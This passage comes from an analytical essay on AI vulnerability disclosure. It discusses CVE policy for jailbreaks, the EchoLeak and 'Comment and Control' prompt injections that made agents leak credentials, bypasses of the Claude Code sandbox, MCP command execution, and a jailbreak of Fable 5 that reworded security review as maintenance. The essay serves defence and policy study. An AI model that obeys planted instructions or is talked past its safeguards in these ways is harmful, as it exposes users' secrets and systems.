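The note still achieved some things that the researchers could not easily have managed alone. CERT/CC took the reports to seven companies and gave them a date to work towards. Longpre and colleagues found that most organisations that receive such reports don't pass them on. The identifier VU#667211 gives people an unambiguous way to refer to the jailbreaks, and the note publicly records when each company in the table was told. If a variant of Inception turns up in 2027, none of those companies can plausibly claim that the idea is new to it. Kuszmar and Liddle got public credit, although CERT/CC misspelled Kuszmar's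 name. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, relayed the descriptions the following week to readers who don't follow CERT/CC's database.

### No CVE number

None of the three jailbreaks seems to have received a CVE number. CERT/CC left the CVE field empty in the April record, and as of July 2026 the January record still had only CERT/CC's own number.

The lack of a fix should not have prevented the assignment of CVE numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current edition took effect in August 2026, the organisations that assign these numbers should do so whether or not a fix is available, and may not refuse only because the technology is AI.

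It is harder to say whether a jailbreak meets the Program's definition of a vulnerability. The definition requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also mentions behaviour that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak does violate a policy, but one about what the model may write. It usually doesn't leak anyone's data or stop a system from working.

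Another rule seems to weigh against assigning a number. Under it, getting past an "inherently imperfect" method of detection or mitigation should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. The rule doesn't mention jailbreaks, but a model's trained refusals fit the description fairly well. Jailbreaks can also fit the exceptions, though. A filter that removes a prompt and then lets the answer through, as ChatGPT's did with Time Bandit, looks like a bad implementation. And if nearly the same words get past eight companies' safeguards, one could argue that the safeguards are fundamentally ineffective.

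Even someone who accepted that argument would have trouble deciding how many CVE numbers to assign. The CVE Program counts vulnerabilities separately if each can be fixed independently, and products that share no vulnerable code should get separate numbers. The April note could therefore need as many as 15, eight for Inception and seven for the other jailbreak. But counting flaws by their fixes makes little sense when no fixes exist. If an assigner still can't decide after a good-faith effort, the Program wants it to err on the side of assigning a number, so that people can at least discuss the issue.

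The maker of a product normally decides first whether a vulnerability gets a CVE number. OpenAI can assign numbers for its own products, but the policy it published in November 2025 excluded jailbreaks, for which it has separate channels (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally assigns no numbers to flaws on its own servers, so Time Bandit would have been ineligible on both grounds. Under the current rules, if the maker declines and the vulnerability is public, a supervising organisation must decide whether it qualifies and can have someone else assign the number.

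The CVE Program has been trying to write clearer guidance on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. Its AI working group was drafting a position in January 2025, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October the group had a draft playbook, and it told the Board that most issues arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves. No final version seems to have come out since. According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, a post for the security company Zafran, the group's early position was that a prompt injection that only gets past detection generally doesn't qualify for a number. The same reasoning would exclude most jailbreaks.

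NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, has argued publicly that models don't belong in the catalogue, with a possible exception for deliberately sabotaged models. In its view, most attacks exploit a model's expected behaviour, so the numbers should go to the applications and to the software that runs the models. But developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a refusal that fails is a failure even if it was expected. NVIDIA does have a point about usefulness, because the customer of an online chatbot has no version for a scanner to check. A number could be more useful for models that people download and run themselves, since an administrator could at least check which model she has.

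In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), CERT/CC staff considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They thought the numbers might open a line of communication between the researchers who study such flaws and the people who run the affected systems. In April 2025 CERT/CC had to rely on its own number for this, without the scanners and databases that draw on CVE.

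### Since April 2025

CERT/CC does not appear to have published another note on a chatbot jailbreak. It still handles many flaws in AI software, but most are ordinary bugs that a vendor can patch. Its notes from late July to mid-August 2026, for example, include six flaws in SGLang, a program for running language models, but none in how a model refuses requests. It is unclear whether CERT/CC decided that notes on jailbreaks weren't worth the effort or nobody brought it another case.

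*Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025), which CERT/CC published on 24 November 2025, is the nearest thing to a successor. It covers Retell AI, a company whose customers can create AI agents that make phone calls in a human-sounding voice. The agents have few safeguards, so a fraudster could use them to make scam calls in bulk. CERT/CC had notified Retell 87 days before publication and four similar companies about two months before, and had received no statement from any of them. It lists the status of all five as "Unknown".

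Kriplani was more candid in the solution field this time, writing that Retell had not released a statement. The note still advised people to avoid giving sensitive information to AI voice agents, and developers to limit what their agents can do and have a person approve risky or high-volume tasks. A reader can act on this, which was not true of the April note. But the advice doesn't fit the threat very well. A fraudster who has set up an agent to make scam calls won't add an approval step, and the person who answers may not realise that the caller is a machine. Retell and its competitors were in the best position to stop the calls, and none of them had replied.

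## AI agents in 2025 and 2026: quiet repairs and a design left unchanged

Larger makers of AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions, such as running commands or sending email) have been easier to reach than Retell AI. They answered researchers, paid some of them and changed their products, but differed widely in what they told customers. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its office assistant and then disclosed it with a CVE number. Over the following winter Anthropic, Google and GitHub handled a weakness that their coding agents shared, and none issued an advisory. Anthropic also declined to change a software design that researchers considered dangerous, so the CVE numbers went to products that others had built on it.

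### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a stranger could get confidential data out of Copilot by sending the company an email, even if nobody clicked on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its repair in May, and Aim Labs published the flaw, which it called EchoLeak, on 11 June. That was at least 131 days after the report, longer than Project Zero would normally have allowed.

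Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so every customer had the repair as soon as Microsoft made it. Although Microsoft could have stayed silent, it confirmed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and described it as "AI command injection", according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything.

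The CVE record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces, gives the affected version only as a dash, so scanners can't use it. But a security manager who reads it learns that outsiders could have reached her company's email through Copilot. She might then check her logs or keep the most sensitive files away from the assistant.

The customer learns less about the class of vulnerability. Aim Labs presented its technique as new, but Willison (2025), in *11th June 2025*, called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He expected the same problem in any system that combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. "No action required" was true of EchoLeak, but a customer could easily assume it was also true of the next assistant she bought.

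### Comment and Control

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store and work together on code. Outsiders can report problems or propose changes to a project, and some projects now have an AI agent read these submissions. The agent often runs in the same place as the project's credentials, the secret keys that give access to its code and paid services.

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, found that instructions in a submission could make such an agent reveal those credentials on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. He called the attack "Comment and Control". Two of the three agents he attacked started work automatically. Someone had to assign the task to the third, GitHub's Copilot agent, but the attacker could hide the instructions from that person. By default, GitHub does not give credentials to an agent examining a change from an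 outsider's copy of the project, so the danger was greatest for projects that had chosen to give agents credentials in such cases.

Guan reported the flaw in Anthropic's agent in October 2025. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the technique could reach more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. He then tested agents from Google and GitHub with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. GitHub at first closed his report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, but reopened it after he showed from the agent's own code that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of leak.

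Guan (2026) published the pattern on 15 April in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*. The table combines his account and his later comments to SecurityWeek with Lyons's account.

| Agent | Reward | What the company did | Notice to users by 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100, in November 2025 | Blocked one system command | A warning in the documentation |
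| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added cautionary instructions to the model's prompt | None reported |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500, in March 2026 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | None reported |

The $100 that Anthropic paid for the report is strangely little for a flaw it rated 9.4 out of 10. Anthropic may have thought the report demonstrated something it already knew, since it said that the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

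### Would an advisory have helped?

Guan's main complaint was that none of the three companies assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. He told Lyons that some users were certainly "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning that they had set their projects to keep using one release. Careful administrators often do this so that an update can't break anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* pointed out that without a number or an advisory, those users' security teams had nothing to track. None of the companies answered Lyons's questions.

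The complaint is fair, but an advisory telling users to upgrade would not have helped them much. Anthropic had blocked one command, and Guan pointed out that a different one would do the same job. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he had not attempted a full bypass of the repair but thought the attack still worked in principle. Google had added more instructions, but the model had just failed to follow the existing ones and still had the same tools. Upgrading either agent would have made a project slightly safer, but its maintainers might have believed it was completely safe.

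Anthropic gave better advice in its documentation. It told projects to use the agent only on trusted contributions, and recommended that a maintainer, someone who runs the project, approve every outsider's submission before the agent processes it. This protects old and new versions alike against any attack the maintainer notices. Guan wanted vendors to go further and give each agent only the tools and credentials its job requires. For example, an agent that summarises problem reports doesn't need permission to change the code.

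### Google's advisory nine days later

On 24 April Google did publish an advisory for Gemini CLI, the program behind its GitHub agent. It describes flaws related to Guan's and credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, not Guan. In one mode, for example, the program ignored the operator's list of permitted commands, so an injected instruction could run commands not on the list.

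The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), is close to what Guan had asked for. It names prompt injection as a route of attack and lists the repaired versions. It includes instructions for projects pinned to an older version to upgrade and check their settings, with separate advice for projects that handle strangers' submissions and those that handle only trusted ones. Google could hardly have made this repair quietly, because the new version changed which settings the program trusted. That would break some projects' automation, and their owners would have wanted to know why.

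The flaw entered the CVE catalogue two months later, on 24 June, as CVE-2026-12537. The official record, CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), covers less than the advisory. It describes an attack through a malicious settings file but doesn't mention prompt injection or the ignored list of commands. Google filed the record under improper input validation instead of CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, so someone searching the catalogue for prompt injection flaws would miss it.

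The severity scores also differ between sources. The advisory gives 10.0 under version 3.1 of the scoring system. The entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), gives 10 under version 4.0 but only 7.8 under version 3.

In August, SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* summarised Novee's work on Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. All three vendors had issued fixes, but Novee said that more than 100 public projects still had similar configurations. CVE-2026-12537 covers only Google's software, and no CVE numbers seem to have been reported for Novee's Claude Code and Codex findings.

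### Repairs that show where to look next

Meged attacked Anthropic's agent repeatedly. Each time he reported a flaw, Anthropic repaired it and paid him. He learned from each repair where the company now drew the line between safe and unsafe actions, and therefore where to look next. By the last round, he was recovering secrets by a route that none of the earlier repairs had closed, he told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, 2026).

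He did not think Anthropic's repairs were careless. In his view, prompt injection only delivered the attack, and the real weakness was in the harness, the ordinary software that screens the model's requests and carries them out. The harness might approve a command because it looked harmless, then later publish the command's output by default. Each step was reasonable on its own, but together they let an attacker extract secrets.

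Meged objected to paying for one bypass at a time, which implies "we consider this closed" while the underlying exposure remains. He preferred Google's wording, an "Update to the Trust Model", because it made clear to readers that the design had changed.

Bargury made a similar complaint about prompts in 2025 but exempted architecture, and Meged's findings would mostly qualify for that exemption. They were well worth reporting because Anthropic could close each route. Giving every route its own CVE number would have informed more people, but it would also have repeated the misleading message Meged described, that each problem was over. Anthropic could have avoided this by saying what the routes had in common.

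### Silent repairs in Claude Code

Claude Code also runs on programmers' own computers, where a sandbox limits which internet addresses it can reach. If the sandbox works, this limit protects the user even when the model follows injected instructions. For part of 2025 and 2026, the sandbox had two serious security flaws.

One setting that should have blocked all connections allowed all of them. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025, and the flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2025-66479. The identifier applied to a software library inside Claude Code, and Anthropic refused a separate one for Claude Code itself because "The root cause is in the library". That is defensible as record-keeping, but most people who use Claude Code have never heard of the library, as Guan pointed out in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Anthropic could have warned them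 without assigning another identifier.

The second hole let a program inside the sandbox reach addresses that the user had not approved. Guan says it had been there since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Anthropic says it found the hole itself, fixed the code on 27 March 2026 and released the fix four days later. Guan reported it on 3 April, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate. He accepts these dates, but objects that the company published no CVE number, advisory or release note.

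*Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the repair was in a public code repository, where "Anyone can view" it. The repository is public, but few customers read code changes to find out whether their security settings have been working. People looking for flaws do read them, as Linux's developers discovered shortly before the Meltdown announcement.

Both holes were ordinary bugs with complete fixes, not a class of LLM vulnerability, so the difficulty of patching a model doesn't explain why Anthropic said so little. Someone who had relied on the sandbox for five months would want to know that it hadn't worked, so they could replace any keys Claude Code could have reached. An update can't recover a key that has already leaked. Perhaps Anthropic thought that customers would get the new version anyway and had nothing more to do. Guan thought that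 vendors could reasonably differ about CVE numbers, but that "the advisory is a must".

### The Model Context Protocol

The third dispute was about software design and had little to do with the model's behaviour. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. Anthropic still maintains the official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to add MCP to their products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

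An application can connect to a tool by starting a small program, called an MCP server, on its own computer. The application gives the SDK a command, and the SDK runs it without checking that it starts an MCP server. This is harmless if the application's developer chose the command, but if the application lets a stranger choose it, the stranger can take over the computer.

Researchers at OX Security first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, and traced it to Anthropic's code. They published their findings on 15 April 2026, the same day as Guan. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that they ran commands on six companies' live services and that nine of the eleven public directories of MCP servers accepted a malicious test entry. The figure of 200,000 servers is an upper estimate of how many might be vulnerable, and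 OX confirmed attacks on far fewer.

Prompt injection was one of four kinds of attack that OX described. Planted text could make the code editor Windsurf run a command without any action by the user. In most of the products OX listed, though, the attacker entered the command through the product's own interface.

### "Expected" behaviour

OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs to run only approved commands, or only commands declared in advance in a manifest file. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". LangChain, whose software GPT Researcher used, gave OX the same answer. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said the issue was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, Anthropic also said that developers were responsible for checking the commands their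 products accepted.

The permission argument fits some of the products. OX listed several code editors and assistants as vulnerable, including Cursor and Anthropic's own Claude Code, but said Windsurf was the only editor in which the attack needed no action from the user. The argument doesn't work for a website where any visitor can enter a command, because the visitor is the attacker and the site's owner has approved nothing.

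A software developer who builds agents defended Anthropic in the comments under the Tom's Hardware article. He argued that restricting the command would not help if the attacker also wrote the program it starts, because that program could contain the malicious code. He thought the CVE numbers belonged to the products. A reader of Hackaday's *How Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol Allows For Easy Remote Execution* (2026) compared MCP to a web server, arguing that nobody would blame the web's protocol if a server's owner configured it to run something destructive.

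These are good answers to the malicious directory entries, where the attacker writes the program, but weaker ones for products that let a stranger enter a command, because a short list of permitted programs might have stopped the attack there. OX argued that "Developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find the danger themselves. It wanted Anthropic to build in a defence for everyone, as operating-system makers had done against SYN flooding.

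But OX's results suggest that a list of approved commands would have been an unreliable defence. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already had one, and the researchers bypassed it with a standard option of a permitted command. They also bypassed a similar list in another product, Upsonic. The manifest seems more promising, because it would have made developers decide in advance what their products could launch. Anthropic is probably right that an SDK can't determine which commands a particular product should accept, but it could still have required developers to opt in to accepting every command.

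### Ten products, one design

OX reported the problem to individual projects more than 30 times. Its table of results lists ten products with CVE numbers, three of them marked as patched. (Two of the ten have the same number, apparently by mistake.) Users of those products could look up the flaws. Someone building a new product on the same SDK would find no entry for the SDK, because Anthropic did not accept that it had a flaw. To learn of the problem from the CVE entries, they would have to notice that several unrelated products had failed in the same way.

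About a week after OX's first report, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with this way of starting servers, according to Head Topics' *Critical Design Flaw in Anthropic's Model Context Protocol*. Most developers using the protocol probably heard of the problem from OX or the press rather than from the revised policy page. When CERT faced a similar division of responsibility over cross-site scripting, it published an advisory addressed to every web developer.

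MCP had its largest revision so far on 28 July 2026. The changes that drew the most attention concern scaling, authorisation and user interfaces. There is no sign that the revision adopted OX's proposals. Kale, who builds agent systems with MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the revision moves still more of the work of enforcing security from the protocol to developers. If he is right, clear warnings to developers matter more now than they did in April.

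### Why a vendor may see nothing to announce

An advisory normally reports that a product has failed to do what its maker intended. GitHub called the leak from its agent a "previously identified architectural limitation". Anthropic had never designed its review agent to resist injection, and it considered MCP's behaviour correct. Neither company therefore saw a failure to report, but nobody had shown their customers the list of known limitations.

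Companies also have a commercial reason to keep quiet. The first vendor to announce that its coding agent can't safely read strangers' submissions would look worse than competitors whose agents have the same weakness, and it would have no fix to offer. Guan thought the pattern probably worked on many other agents, including those that read email or workplace messages. The makers of those agents would also have benefited from a warning, but no single vendor was responsible for giving them one.

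Guan himself kept the pattern private for about six months while he and his colleagues tested and reported one agent after another. He had good reason, because publishing in October would have exposed Google's and GitHub's users before either company knew about the problem. A coordinator might have shortened the wait by contacting the makers of similar agents at once, as CERT/CC did with the jailbreaks of 2025.

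Anthropic could have warned its users without waiting for any of this. It had already written advice to use its agent only on trusted contributions, and that advice reveals almost nothing about how to attack the agent. But it put the advice in the documentation, where projects that had already installed the agent had little reason to look.

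## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a reported jailbreak that took a model offline

Anthropic had much less choice in June 2026 than the makers of coding agents, who decided for themselves how much to tell customers about weaknesses they could not fully repair. Three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a jailbreak that Amazon had found, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The model returned nearly three weeks later with a stricter filter. Anthropic then published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, under which publishing a technique can raise its rating.

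### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which defenders use such models to check their own systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with more safeguards, including classifiers, which are AI filters that block requests or answers that look dangerous.

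Researchers at Amazon tested the safeguards and found a way past them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested he tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, but Anthropic probably had no more than two days before the government knew.

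Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reposted, Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had cut off everyone.

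The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented. Ten days earlier, in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump had asked officials to design a voluntary scheme for showing powerful models to the government before release. The order states that its section on such models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. The Miami Herald reported that the Commerce Department relied instead on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

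On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to named organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, gives the fullest independent description in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it cooperated when they presented the task as ordinary maintenance. They then turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs, in several manual steps. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same answers to learn where the flaws are.

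Anthropic argued that none of this was unique to Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* did not mention that code and referred to "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

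Anthropic had a lot to lose, because it had filed to go public and the controls had shut down its best products. Moussouris is the best check on its account, though an imperfect one. Anthropic chose her and sent her the report, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. She agreed that the work was routine defence, and said the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing code.

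Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter adds little to what she and Anthropic had said about the jailbreak, though it does show how much defenders value these models.

Amazon has said little publicly about the finding. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud division AWS, wrote that Amazon's testers had worked with Anthropic on the new safeguards, and she praised the result. She did not describe the original finding or say how serious she thought it was. Amazon had several interests in the case, as an investor of at least $13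 billion in Anthropic, a seller of Fable 5 and a member of Glasswing.

In the week Fable 5 launched, another researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safeguards, separately from Amazon's report. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*.

### The government's side

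The government did not publish its letter or its evidence, so its case is known mainly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. Fortune (2026) reports that other officials called the controls a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access "rather than dismissing [it] as isolated".

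An official also told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This helps explain why Anthropic's tests on weaker models didn't persuade anyone. Anthropic was comparing what the jailbreak produced with what other models could produce, while the government seems to have been thinking about everything else the safeguards were blocking. If simple rewording got past the safeguards in the first week, a better technique might reach the abilities that only Mythos has.

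Testing before the launch partly addressed this worry, since government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But when Anthropic released the model, it said it expected someone to find one eventually.

Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. The claim remains unconfirmed, and the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Evidence of real attacks would have justified much more urgency, as it does under Project Zero's policy, but it would not obviously have justified 90 minutes if other models gave the same answers.

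The jailbreak also came at a bad time for Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Officials were also unhappy about which foreign organisations had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials might well have phoned another company and given it a few weeks to respond.

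In 2018 members of Congress complained that Intel had not told the government about Spectre. In the Fable 5 case, officials heard about the reported jailbreak within days, and the model went offline. A company that finds a weakness in a partner's model may now be more reluctant to tell ministers or officials, even when they could help fix it.

### A filter that blocks one technique

Officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic responded with a mitigation, a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It gives no figure for reworded versions of the technique. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

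The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday programming. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Moussouris had predicted something like this when she wrote that trying to fix the problem would only weaken the model for defence.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same attack code. So if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the classifier hardly limits them, but it interrupts programmers more often. It may still be worthwhile if it blocks related techniques that would give attackers something more dangerous, but Anthropic has not shown that it does.

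The technique became public before the filter was ready. Anthropic outlined it on the night of the shutdown, and Moussouris described it more precisely within days. This did little harm because nobody could try it on Fable 5 while the model was offline and, according to Anthropic, the technique wasn't needed on the other models. Few developers will be able to discuss a jailbreak openly while the affected model is completely offline.

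### Rating a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. After restoring access, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

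| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works for | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or attacks |
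| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or very easy to find |

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise this level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in itself, it combines dangerously with other known weaknesses, or no mitigation is likely soon.

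The one-way rule makes it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing result, but it doesn't remove the developer's influence, because someone still has to choose the four scores. Capability gain matters most, and an outsider often can't check it without access to the model and the jailbreak.

### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. This flaw in Log4j, a logging program built into a lot of business software, became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own commands on other people's servers.

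In two versions of the example, this happens in December 2021, and no other tool can find the flaw. The jailbreak gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, so it is rated as more severe. In the third version, it happens today, when Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is therefore zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in all three versions.

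The example also shows why the sum sets only a minimum level. In 2021, a technique that found Log4Shell and nothing else would have scored zero for breadth, which would have lowered its total. But a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software can do enormous damage even if the technique that found it never works again, and Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for raising the level.

A rating therefore needs a date. An administrator who reads in 2028 that a jailbreak was rated CJS-3 in 2026 can't tell whether that rating still applies. An assessor could presumably repeat the calculation and get a lower result, since the ban on lowering a level applies to judgement, not to new facts.

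By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and rate CJS-0, however simple the technique was. An official who thought it exposed abilities unique to Mythos would give it a much higher starting score. The scale would not have settled the argument in June, but it would have given both sides a question they could test, which they did not find during the calls that Friday.

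The scale is less suited to a weakness that many companies' models share. Its breadth criterion counts kinds of attack, not affected products, so a jailbreak gets no extra points for working on eight services. In an April 2025 note, CERT/CC treated that kind of reach across services as raising the risk. The score for capability gain could even fall as a weakness spreads, because each developer could point out that attackers can get the same help from its competitors' models.

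### How publication changes the rating

A published technique gets the full score for discoverability, so a researcher may push her own finding into a higher band by publishing it. This is reasonable as a measure of the danger from attackers, given what followed the publication of SYN flooding code in 1996. CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws, has worked similarly. Version 3 had optional adjustments that lowered a score while no attack code was available, and lowered it again once there was an official fix.

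The draft's weak point is how it scores techniques that are kept secret. A technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, but zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a technique that meets both conditions could get either score. Amazon's was in roughly this position for its first few days. Others can still find a technique while its reporter stays silent, as happened with Kaminsky's DNS flaw. It would be safer to score such a technique on how hard it is to find, and to give much less credit for the reporter's silence.

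None of the four axes measures how much publication helps defenders. Anthropic acknowledges this benefit for flaws in ordinary software, writing in the same post that "defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain". The Log4Shell example depends on it, since the rating drops to zero partly because everyone learned about the flaw. Publishing a jailbreak helps defenders less, but other developers can still test their own models, deployers can screen for the technique, and customers can decide how much to rely on a safeguard that someone has bypassed.

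It would be odd to subtract these benefits from a severity score, because a published jailbreak is easier to misuse. Whether the scale treats publication fairly depends more on how people use the score. Anthropic proposes using it to decide how urgently to respond. A higher score after publication would then help defenders by making the company respond faster, although it might also tempt a researcher whose emails have gone unanswered to publish. After June, it is easy to imagine a government using the score to decide whether a model can stay available. The developer could then lose its product because a jailbreak was published, so it would have a strong reason to bind researchers to secrecy.

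Anthropic could reduce the problem by always publishing the four scores next to the level. Readers would then see whether a jailbreak had become more capable or only better known.

### When no mitigation is near

The other reason Anthropic gives for raising a level is that a jailbreak exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Moussouris thought Amazon's technique did this. But it is unclear whether an assessor could raise the level if capability gain is zero.

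This ground makes sense as a guide to urgency, since people stay exposed for longer. But it complicates disclosure, because a jailbreak with no mitigation in sight already has a higher level, and publication could raise it further. The developer therefore has the strongest reasons for secrecy when there is no fix to wait for, and customers would be relying on the safeguard for longer than usual without knowing that it fails.

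A high severity level could instead be a reason to warn customers early, but Anthropic's two posts don't commit the company to telling them anything at any level. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the threshold is very high. Herzog described the commitments as service-level agreements, but neither post gives a response time for less severe jailbreaks.

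### Who hears about the next one

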